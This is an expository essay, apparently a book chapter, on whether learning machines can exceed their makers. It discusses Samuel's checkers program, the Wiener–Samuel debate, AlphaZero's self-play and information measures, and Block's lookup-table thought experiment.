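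Ashby's example had a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible values. Testing complete answers at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and testing a million every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. Testing the parts separately would take 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one a second. The selection amplifier is therefore practical only for problems that people can break into parts, or that they already know enough about to rule out most of the possible answers. Ashby hoped that many social and economic problems were like this, but he did not show that they were.

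He thought chess was an unusually bad case, because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position. He also greatly overestimated how long a machine would need to look ahead. He imagined ten pieces on each side with six possible moves each, and calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would take nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. But he counted as though all ten pieces moved at every turn. Only one does, so there are about 60⁴ sequences, or 13 million, which the machine would check in 13 seconds.

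### Samuel's draughts program

By the time Ashby wrote about amplifiers, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a program that learned to play draughts (checkers). *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the program in enough detail to separate what Samuel gave it from what it learned.

The program could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it normally looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending. It scored each position it reached and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. The score was a sum of features, such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight.

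Changing the weights can change which position the program rates higher. Suppose one position scores 3 for mobility and 0 for the centre, and another scores 1 and 3. If mobility has a weight of 4 and the centre a weight of 2, the first position rates higher, by 12 to 10. If we swap the weights, the second rates higher, by 14 to 6. A program with the wrong weights will therefore choose the wrong moves, however fast it calculates.

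Samuel tried two kinds of learning. The first was rote learning, in which the program saved positions with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If it looked three moves ahead in a later game and found a saved position, that position's score already reflected three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then save the new score and build on it later.

At first, Samuel's draughts program could reach a winning position and then fail to finish the game. With two kings against one, almost every move leaves the position won, so the program could move its kings back and forth indefinitely. Samuel dealt with this by slightly reducing the magnitude of a score for every move between the current position and the expected result, which made the program favour quick wins and slow defeats.

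After storing about 53,000 positions, Samuel's program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least twenty times as many positions. He rated the program as a better-than-average novice. The program used its stored positions much as the navigator uses a table of logarithms, except that it had compiled the table itself.

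The second kind of learning changed the weights. Samuel gave the program a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time, and had it play against itself as Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula as it played, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game.

Alpha compared the score its formula had given a position with the score it obtained a move later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the formula had probably undervalued the position, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. Alpha kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set the weights from the record. A feature that repeatedly came last went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place.

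If Alpha won (or, in later tests, won most of its games), Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set the weight of the leading feature in Alpha's formula to zero, in case the formula had reached a point where no small change would improve it.

This method could have rewarded a useless formula, such as one that counted the squares on the board. Its result would never change, so it would always agree with itself. Samuel prevented this by giving one more feature, the advantage in pieces, a fixed positive weight, so the program had to treat capturing the opponent's pieces as good. If he had made that weight negative, the program would have learned to get better at losing.

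Samuel supplied the rules, the method of looking ahead, the form of the scoring formula, the fixed feature and the list of 38 others. Some of the 38 resembled ideas expert players use, and he had found others more or less by accident. He did not supply the best set of sixteen features or their weights, and in most cases he did not know whether a feature should count for or against a position.

There are about 22 billion ways to choose sixteen features from 38, so picking one particular set would take about 34 bits, and deciding whether each feature counts for or against would take another sixteen. The program needed fewer bits than this because it didn't have to find one particular formula. If a tenth of all possible formulas were about equally good, finding one of them would take only about three bits. Self-play did most of the selection, however much was needed.

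### How good was it?

Samuel's best-known claim is that his draughts program could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote it. The test results he reported were more modest and included no score against Samuel himself. In a first series of 28 self-play games, the program began extremely badly and ended as what Samuel called a better-than-average player, though its learning was erratic. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during the series found it tricky but beatable. After the 28 games, it still had not learned to win one of the standard endings with two kings against one.

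The claim that Samuel's program outplayed him is still believable, because it could beat him without being very good at draughts, and he had no reason to exaggerate its skill at his own expense. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, also reports that it began beating him quite early.

Samuel's program gained a much higher reputation in 1962, when a later version beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's publicity presented as a master. IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* still describes the program as having played "championship level checkers". *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, by the team behind Chinook, a far stronger draughts program of the 1990s, reports that the game was a draw until Nealey made a serious mistake. Samuel's program then weakened its back row, a mistake that earlier commentators had missed. Nealey could have gained a king and drawn, but he didn't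 see it. The program won one game against a player who missed two chances to draw, which falls short of championship standard.

### Wiener and Samuel

The best-known dispute about what Samuel's program showed had taken place two years earlier. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, had learned that the program had beaten its author. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and the draughts program was his main evidence. He conceded that its list of features was rigid and its endgame clumsy, but he thought its unexpected tactics and the weights it had arrived at showed originality.

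Samuel wrote a rebuttal to Wiener, which *Science* published that September. According to the abridged version in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he said that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, except when it malfunctions. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the phrase "Wiener to the contrary", which the abridged version omits. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He allowed that a program might change its own rules or design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed.

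The two men agreed on what had happened on the draughts board. Both held that the program could beat its author, and both knew that it had followed his instructions and arrived at weights he had not chosen.

Much of the quarrel between Samuel and Wiener was about the words "put in". Samuel counted anything that followed from his instructions as something he had put in, including weights he could not have named beforehand, so nothing the program did could have counted against him. Wiener meant what the programmer knew or could foresee, and by that standard the program did produce something new. Each was right in his own sense of the words. But Samuel's sense gives the conservation principle very little support. If a maker can "put in" abilities he doesn't have himself, then a product can outplay him even though he put in everything that comes out.

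They did disagree about whether people could keep control of such machines, which is a matter of fact. Wiener granted that we may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried that machines act so much faster than people that we might understand it too late to control it, like a driver who works out what is happening after the car has hit the wall. Even a machine with no will could do a great deal of damage by carrying out its instructions before anyone noticed what was wrong with them. We can measure, at least in particular cases, how quickly a machine acts and how long people need to understand what it is doing.

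Samuel remained unconvinced, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on Wiener's work long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as almost paranoid and his fears as largely unjustified. Yet the two held similar views about where the danger came from. Wiener said in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel, in his 1981 comments, endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of machines are those of our own stupidity and not of an independent will.

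Their other real disagreement concerned people. Samuel argued that anyone who rejects his view must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as a machine's. A third possibility is that work can be a person's own whatever caused it, as the daughter's reasoning was her own even though her parents taught her. If so, the program's skill wasn't necessarily Samuel's just because everything it did followed from his rules. Samuel did not explain what the human will adds to these causes, as he needed to do to keep his distinction between people and machines.

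He mentioned one possible exception, machines built as randomly connected "neural nets". He wrote that nobody would know their internal connections, so their behaviour would be unpredictable and they might be dangerous. The largest that anyone could build at the time were closer to the nervous system of a flatworm than to a human brain. He thought that if practical ones ever appeared, they would need much closer study than he or Wiener had been able to give them.

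## AlphaZero: skill from the rules alone

Samuel's draughts program found its own weights, but he gave it the list of features to weigh. Nearly sixty years later, DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built game-playing programs that needed no such list. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, in which two players try to surround territory with black and white stones. AlphaZero used almost the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind described both programs in 2017 papers and published a fuller account of AlphaZero in *Science* in 2018.

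DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned from the moves of human experts before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that they wanted to do without such help because, for some problems, human knowledge costs too much to collect, can't be trusted or doesn't exist.

### What the makers supplied

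*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero, which consisted of the rules, a method of scoring, the grid shape of the board and the fact that turning or reflecting the board changes nothing. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, because pawns in chess and shogi move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero had the rules, the grid, a maximum length for games and the typical number of legal moves, which set how much random variation to add. Nobody gave it any openings or told it that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

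The makers supplied a lot that wasn't about chess. They designed a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers), a method of searching through moves, and a procedure for adjusting the numbers. They also provided 5,000 specialised chips to play the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network. But they used the same design and almost the same settings for all three games, and trained a separate copy for each, so the design alone can't explain why one copy is good at chess and another at shogi.

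### The self-play loop

The network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each move, and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its adjustable numbers start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. AlphaZero improves them as follows:

1. In each position, the program simulates 800 continuations. It prefers moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of each continuation.
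2. The program plays a move, favouring those it explored most. The same network plays both sides.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network, bringing its move probabilities closer to the share of the search that each move received, and its predictions closer to the result of the game.
5. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network.

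Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 percent and predicts a result of 0.2. After looking ahead, the program spends 400 of its 800 simulations on the knight move, and it wins the game. Training then pushes the probability towards 50 percent and the prediction towards 1, the value of a win. The prediction's error is the square of its distance from the result, so a prediction of 0.2 has an error of 0.64, while 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25. Each adjustment is small because the network's internal numbers also have to work for every other position.

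The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggests alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. Early in training, the search is reliable only near the end of a game, where it can reach checkmate. Once the network evaluates those late positions well, the search can use its evaluations to judge slightly earlier ones. Samuel's program also learned from what it found by looking ahead.

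### From random moves to beating the champions

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, over 29 million games, and won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

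Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network and was stronger at first, but the self-taught network defeated it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network rediscovered standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later preferred previously unknown variations. Yet it was slow to grasp "ladders", long chains of captures that human players learn about very early.

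In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours and played 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours. Stockfish still worked on roughly Samuel's principle of looking ahead and adding up weighted features, though its features were far better. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

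The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the exact margin doesn't mean much. AlphaZero could almost certainly outplay its makers, though, since chess programs had been beating the best human players for years. The nine hours of training are also a little misleading, because AlphaZero used five thousand chips, and one chip would have needed more than five years to do the same work.

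AlphaGo Zero's skill came from computation during play as well as during training. Its Elo rating was 5,185 when it looked ahead, but 3,055 when it just played the move its network rated most likely. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about three games in four.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, looked ahead without using the rules, because it had learned to predict what mattered about the consequences of its moves. Stockfish began using a neural network in 2020. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source remake of AlphaZero, was still competing at the top level when Schut, Tomašev and colleagues wrote about it in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

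### Why training seems to add almost nothing

The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the learning procedure is short too, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* where the information in those numbers came from. By standard measures, the numbers contain hardly any information.

One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros and the first million digits of π both have very low complexity, because short programs can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

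If a program f turns an input x into an output y, we can print y by joining the shortest program for x to the shortest version of f, with a few instructions to run one on the result of the other. This gives

K(y) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The output can't be much more complex than the program and its input together.

Here x is the rules of chess, f is the learning program and y is the trained network. Suppose x and f together take up 100 kilobytes, and the network's numbers fill 40 megabytes. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is still only about 100 kilobytes, because running f on x again would reproduce it. This assumes that the random choices in training came from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long series that looks random. Real dice would add to the complexity, but as Bigelow told Ashby, dice contain no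 information about chess.

Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty, leads to a similar result. If a friend tosses a coin in another room, and a witness who is right three times out of four tells you how it landed, the report gives you about 0.19 of the one bit you need to settle the question. Copying the report or feeding it into a supercomputer won't tell you any more about the coin. For that you would need another witness, or a look at the coin. By the data processing inequality, if W is the coin, X the report and Y anything calculated from the report, then Y can't carry more information about W than X does.

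AlphaZero calculated everything from the rules of chess, with no other source of information about the game. The rules already determine the best move in every position. In Shannon's sense, someone who knows them has no uncertainty about the best moves, so training could not reduce it. People who argue that evolution needs a designer have appealed to a similar "conservation of information". Someone who defends this principle could say that all of AlphaZero's skill was there before its first game.

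### The cost of getting from the rules to the moves

Neither measure includes computing time. A short program could play perfect chess by working backwards, as Samuel's did, but from the end of every possible line of play. But chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, according to *Learning to Play*. A machine that examined a billion billion of them a second would need about three thousand billion billion years to examine each one once. So although the rules determine the best moves, no one can find them this way in practice.

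The same thing happens with the factors of a number. 8,051 is the product of two primes, and anyone who knows the number has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about what they are. To find them, we can divide by each prime in turn until the twenty-third, 83, gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. If somebody tells us the factors, we can check them with a single multiplication.

The same short program could in principle factor a 600-digit product of two large primes, but no known method would finish on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A person who obtained the factors could read messages others had encrypted with that number, which almost nobody else could do. By Kolmogorov's measure, though, she would have gained almost no information, because a short program can compute the factors from the number.

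AlphaZero's network is useful for much the same reason, although it contains good approximations rather than exact answers. Its makers knew the rules and how to write the program, but they did not have the results of 44 million games. Computation supplied those, much as coal supplied most of the energy for Ashby's stoker.

AlphaZero doesn't violate the Kolmogorov inequality, which is a theorem. But anyone who uses the inequality as a conservation principle has to treat everything that follows from what the makers wrote down as already present in it, as Samuel did in his quarrel with Wiener. The principle then sets no limit on how well a program can play.

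### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that does take the cost of computing into account. They called it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Imagine sending someone a large set of data in two parts: a program that predicts the data, and the corrections needed wherever its predictions fall short. A longer program may need fewer corrections. Among all the programs that can run within some time limit T, we choose the program P that minimises the expected length of the whole message:

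|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average length of the corrections for data X. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much pattern an observer with that much time can extract, and the second is the "time-bounded entropy", which measures what still looks random.

Suppose the data are a million bits long. If they are coin tosses, the best program is perhaps a hundred bits long and treats heads and tails as equally likely, so the epiplexity is only about a hundred bits and the entropy is about a million. If the best program is 50,000 bits long and reduces the corrections to 600,000 bits, the message shrinks to 650,000 bits and the epiplexity is 50,000.

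On this measure, a computation can create information. A secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so they face only 256 bits of uncertainty. Finzi and colleagues proved that nearly all the million bits are unpredictable to an observer with a realistic time limit.

The proof depends on a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography, and it concerns noise, which won't improve chess play. The proof about patterns gives a much weaker result. It also relies on a cryptographic assumption, and it shows that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. That guaranteed growth is far too slow to explain a network like AlphaZero's.

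For patterns, the better evidence comes from experiments. Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule changes each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained neural networks to predict what a row would look like after 48 steps, with one of three rules:

| Rule | How training went | Epiplexity | What still looked random |
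|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The networks quickly learned to predict the row | Low | Little |
| 30 | The networks made no progress | Low | Nearly everything |
| 54 | The networks kept improving slowly | High | A moderate amount |

The rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much that was worth learning. Using computing power therefore doesn't guarantee useful information. On this view, part of what AlphaZero's makers contributed was choosing a process that would produce useful information.

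In another experiment, a closer parallel to AlphaZero, networks had to predict a row after 64 steps of rule 54. Those that predicted the final row directly did better with more computing power, and their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning which patterns move along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, a network that worked through the steps in between did better still, and epiplexity fell sharply. That network could apply the rule repeatedly, so it no longer needed the longer list of patterns.

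Finzi and colleagues pointed out that a short program could play chess perfectly with unlimited computing power, while AlphaZero needs tens of millions of numbers to play well. If they are right, much of what strong players, including humans, know about chess substitutes for calculation that nobody could finish.

The measure has weaknesses, some of which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Searching all programs for the best one is impossible in practice, so they estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods, based on how quickly a network's errors fall during training, isn't rigorous and typically gives figures several times larger than the more careful method. They discussed AlphaZero only as an example and did not measure its epiplexity. A high epiplexity also doesn't mean that the patterns are useful for a particular task, so even an exact figure would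 not measure how well a program plays.

A new definition of information doesn't refute theorems about the old ones, as a defender of the conservation principle could point out. But the principle was supposed to limit how intelligent a product can be, and how well a player performs depends on which moves it can find before its time runs out, so only a measure of information that includes time is relevant. The defender could better reply, as with the pocket calculator, that computation supplied answers without supplying intelligence.

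### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

There is some evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero, and not just use it as a navigator can use a table of logarithms without learning anything about logarithms. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts can be recovered quite accurately from the activity inside the trained network, although the network had never seen a human game. This doesn't prove that the network used those concepts to choose its moves, but it suggests that what it learned isn't entirely foreign to human players.

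Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns connected with its choice of moves, and kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. According to the 2023 preprint, this test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then discarded 27.1 percent of the remainder because they were not new compared with human play, which left about 17 of every thousand candidates.

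In the next stage, four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, which gave a baseline. They then studied examples along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried positions they had not seen before. All four did better than their baseline.

Four players is a small sample, and comparing their scores before and after can't show exactly what they learned. They may have picked up the concepts, or they may have come to expect the kind of unusual move that AlphaZero tends to play. A player can also find the right move without being able to explain it, as the students in Lille built faster wheels without understanding them any better. Still, these players had very little left to learn from other humans, and some of what they learned came from a program that started with only the rules.

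The grandmasters studied only a few concepts, after the researchers had filtered out most of the candidates. Some of the discarded candidates may have been meaningless, and others may be concepts that AlphaZero can use but nobody yet knows how to teach. If the grandmasters could learn everything in the network, it would no longer exceed them.

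## A machine that looks up every answer

AlphaZero's makers couldn't have written down its moves, because they didn't know them. Philosophers have also imagined the opposite case, a machine whose makers wrote down every answer in advance. This machine is probably the best example for defenders of the conservation principle, because everything clever in its performance came from its makers.

### The gramophone objection

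The idea began as an objection to intelligent robots. According to the objection, the wit in a robot's good joke belongs to its programmer, just as the musicianship in a gramophone recording of a sonata belongs to the violinist. *Can Machines Think?*, a reply to Turing's 1950 paper, applied the comparison to feelings. If a machine said it had toothache, we would not take this as we would from a person, and we might suppose it had a gramophone record inside. In a more recent version in *The American Scholar*, crediting a computer with thought because its output looks thoughtful is like expecting to find an orchestra inside a CD player.

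The philosopher Paul Ziff made a related argument in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959). He held that only living things can literally have feelings, and that what a robot does depends on the whim of its maker. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), a defence of Ziff, gives the example of a robot built to act tired after lifting a feather. We would learn something about its maker's sense of humour from its behaviour, but nothing about tiredness. Ziff thought this was true of robots generally, however lifelike, so the only psychological truths to be found in studying them are about the people who build them.

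J. J. C. Smart objected three months later in *Professor Ziff on robots*, and Putnam (1964) responded to the gramophone argument in *Robots*. Putnam agreed that a robot whose brain was only a library of routines, each imagined in full by the programmer, would be uninteresting. But a programmer could also build a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn and grows up among people. If it eventually made up a joke, people who laughed would not be appreciating the programmer's wit, because the programmer had invented only "a system which could one day produce new jokes".

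Putnam also answered the point about whims. Surgeons with advanced enough techniques could change a person's character, perhaps turning a criminal into a good citizen. If the operation left him able to learn and change, he would still be a person. So the fact that somebody else could have made a robot behave differently doesn't show that the robot has no character.

Putnam also imagined discovering that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated everything we would ever say. He wrote that if the gramophone argument were sound, it would follow that we are not conscious. This is a good reply about consciousness, which was Putnam's subject, but it is less convincing about wit. We might well credit our creators with our jokes if they had composed each one and stored it in our heads, but not if they had only predicted them. A pupil's mistake is still the pupil's own, even if the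 teacher knew exactly what it would be. The gramophone comparison therefore fits only machines whose answers somebody supplied, rather than merely foresaw.

### Every conversation of an hour

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that fits the comparison almost perfectly. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason.

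The machine has to pass Turing's conversation test, now called the Turing Test, by typing replies to a judge for an hour. There are only so many words in English and only so much that people can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined a very large team of programmers who record every conversation in which one side's contributions make sense. To keep that side convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a keyboard to answer silly questions. The machine then works like this:

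1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types a reply.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues this way until the hour is up. In a version that stores less, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on. If the judge could choose from only three remarks at each turn, a conversation of two turns each would require 3 + 9 = 12 replies, and one of ten turns each would require 88,572.

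The machine only matches strings of letters, but it could crack jokes, admit that it was wrong and complain about the questions. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He concluded that behaviour alone can't make something intelligent, because how it produces that behaviour also matters.

A machine like this could still outperform each of its makers. If one programmer is good at puns and another at physics, the machine can be good at both. The chain argument is right about the machine's performance, but only in the sense that it is right about an encyclopedia, which can cover more than any one of its contributors knows.

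Block compared his machine with a two-way radio. When you talk to an intelligent person over a radio, nobody credits the radio with the sensible replies. Nor does the examination candidate with a professor in his earpiece get credit for his answers. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear your question, but Block's programmers never hear the judge, because they finish their work before the conversation begins. The machine therefore has a capacity to respond that the radio lacks, but in Block's view this capacity isn't intelligence.

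He also told the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, one with the black pieces and the other with the white. When the first grandmaster makes a move, Jones plays it against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's answer against the first. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, and Jones is certain to get either two draws or a win and a loss, which is a splendid result for someone who may barely know the game. He didn't even think of the trick himself, since he read about it in a comic book. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story was true.)

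Jones's results are not evidence either way about whether he is intelligent, and he might be a brilliant chemist. The example shows only that a performance can mislead us when it repeats somebody else's. To conclude that the lookup machine has no intelligence of its own, we also need to know that it does nothing but match strings. Block stipulated this, but we would have to find out whether it was true of a real machine.

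### Was this answer somebody else's?

Block said that his verdict did not assume that all the intelligence a program exhibits belongs to its programmers, which would extend the verdict to every machine. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he expected that they would do so by giving it ways of learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked very hard to produce it. But when the lookup machine makes a pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation.

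This suggests that we can test for derived intelligence by asking whether somebody else thought of that exact answer earlier and whether the system gives it because they did. Without the second question, a pupil who proved a theorem unaided would get no credit if Euclid had proved it first.

An entry in a logarithm table clearly counts as derived, because somebody worked it out and a printer copied it.

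Unlike a machine that looks up every answer, a theorem prover, which searches for proofs by applying rules to statements, usually finds proofs that its programmer didn't store. Suppose a programmer gives one the rules of algebra and the definitions of odd and even, and asks it to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2a + 2b + 2, and regroups this as 2(a + b + 1), which is even. The programmer almost certainly knew the proof already, but the program didn't get it from her. If she had stored the finished proof, the program would only have repeated it. If she had stored just the hint to write odd numbers as 2a + 1, she would have supplied that step and the program would have worked out the rest.

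A pupil's answers are often mixed in the same way. When asked for 7 × 8, she remembers that it is 56 because her teacher told her. When asked for 17 × 8, she adds 80 and 56 to get 136. Her teacher taught her the method and the 56, and could have predicted the result, but nobody had told her that the answer was 136.

The test is harder to apply when a system adapts stored material. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, could turn the remark "You don't agree with me" into the question "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" by exchanging the pronouns and adding a stock opening. It could do the same with remarks Weizenbaum had never considered, so he need not have thought of a particular question beforehand. But he had thought of the pattern, which was the only clever part. Asking only whether somebody thought of "this very answer" therefore gives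 ELIZA too much credit. We also have to ask how much of the answer the program had to work out.

A table that nobody composed raises another difficulty. No one had worked out the last digits of the π printout beforehand, but the printout is no more intelligent than a table of logarithms compiled by hand. The computer calculated the digits, and the printout only records them. Samuel's draughts program had compiled its own table of positions, so it was more like a comedian repeating her own joke. A system seems to deserve credit for an answer only if it worked the answer out itself, either now or earlier.

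That still doesn't settle whether the working out was intelligent. Block imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It could answer a question nobody had ever asked you, even if neither you nor its programmers had thought of the answer. He suspected this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, though he admitted he hadn't fully made the case. In one variation, a little man inside a robot works out your replies from a manual without understanding them, much as in John Searle's Chinese room, the next case.

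Block saw that the origin of the answers could not fully explain why his lookup machine lacked intelligence. In a footnote, he wrote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to credit, a possibility that a later case explores. In his view, the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary, whether or not programmers wrote its table. So we can use the test to decide whom to credit for an answer, but whether the machine thinks depends on what happens inside it. Block said that thinking requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but he wished he could say more about what this richness was.

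Those who agree with Ziff have a different reason for denying that a machine's intelligence is its own. According to *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, a factory robot may repeatedly fail to weld a joint that is out of position, but any frustrated intentions belong to the people running the production line. The robot has no needs or interests, so its purposes come from people even if its methods don't. AlphaZero might be an example, since its makers decided that it should play to win. But a student who solves a problem only because her teacher set it has still solved it herself. If a machine's purposes come from people, that may be a good reason to doubt that it wants anything, but it doesn't show that somebody else found its answers.

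### Is something wrong with the conversation?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agreed that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argued that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, Block has not shown that internal processes matter to whether a system is intelligent, and his example even supports a form of behaviourism.

One might look for such a fault in the machine's replies about its surroundings. It can tell the judge correctly whether it is raining only by luck, because its programmers wrote the replies long before. Block considered a version of this objection, about recent events in the Middle East, and replied that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news. The programmers could simulate a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

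He also argued that the programmers could extend the table to cover the senses. He imagined Martians who are like us except that their eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. There are only finitely many such pictures, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and write down what a robot should do after each. If it were raining, that robot would look out of the window and correctly report the rain.

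The list would be absurdly long, since even a ten-by-ten grid of dots allows about 10³⁰ different pictures. But if we grant Block such a list, a critic has to find a fault in the behaviour of a robot that does everything a person would do. It is hard to see what that fault could be, so the objection that the machine is ignorant of its surroundings seems to work only against the version that types.

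### A table too large to exist

Block also estimated how large the table for an hour's conversation would have to be. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's test would take about a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

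The smaller version, in which the programmers write one reply to each possibility, is still very large. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the programmers need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. By the same figures, the sixth reply alone would require 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber reported a stricter result in *…“blockhead” argument…*. He calculated from the physical limits on how much information space and time can store and transmit that a memorising machine could pass a Turing Test of no more than a few seconds, which he thought too short to count as a Turing Test.

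Block had already replied that his machine needed only to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and one imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. He added that, for all physicists knew, matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case a table of any size would fit inside a head. He also imagined electron-sized creatures who agree to record the table.

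This is a reasonable defence of his original argument. But Shieber's result matters a great deal when we judge a machine that somebody has actually built. If such a machine converses sensibly for an hour on any topic the judge chooses, it can't just be reading from a complete table. It must be working out some of its replies, so the simplest form of the gramophone objection can't be true of it. This holds even for language models, which have memorised some of their training text.

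A machine without a complete table may still not be intelligent. Block suggested that a machine with relatively few stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well in a long test as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention. The physical limit rules out a machine that relies on memory alone, but not one that also uses tricks, and Block thought that such a machine would be no more intelligent than one with the complete table.

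Daniel Dennett used the size of the table differently, suggesting that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosion in the amount of searching required. This would exclude the lookup machine and include a program like AlphaZero, which examines a tiny fraction of the possible games. Block answered that the amended definition refers to how a system produces its replies, so Dennett had conceded the main point. He also wondered whether people would qualify, since human thinking may only delay the explosion long enough to be useful.

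### Who filled in the table?

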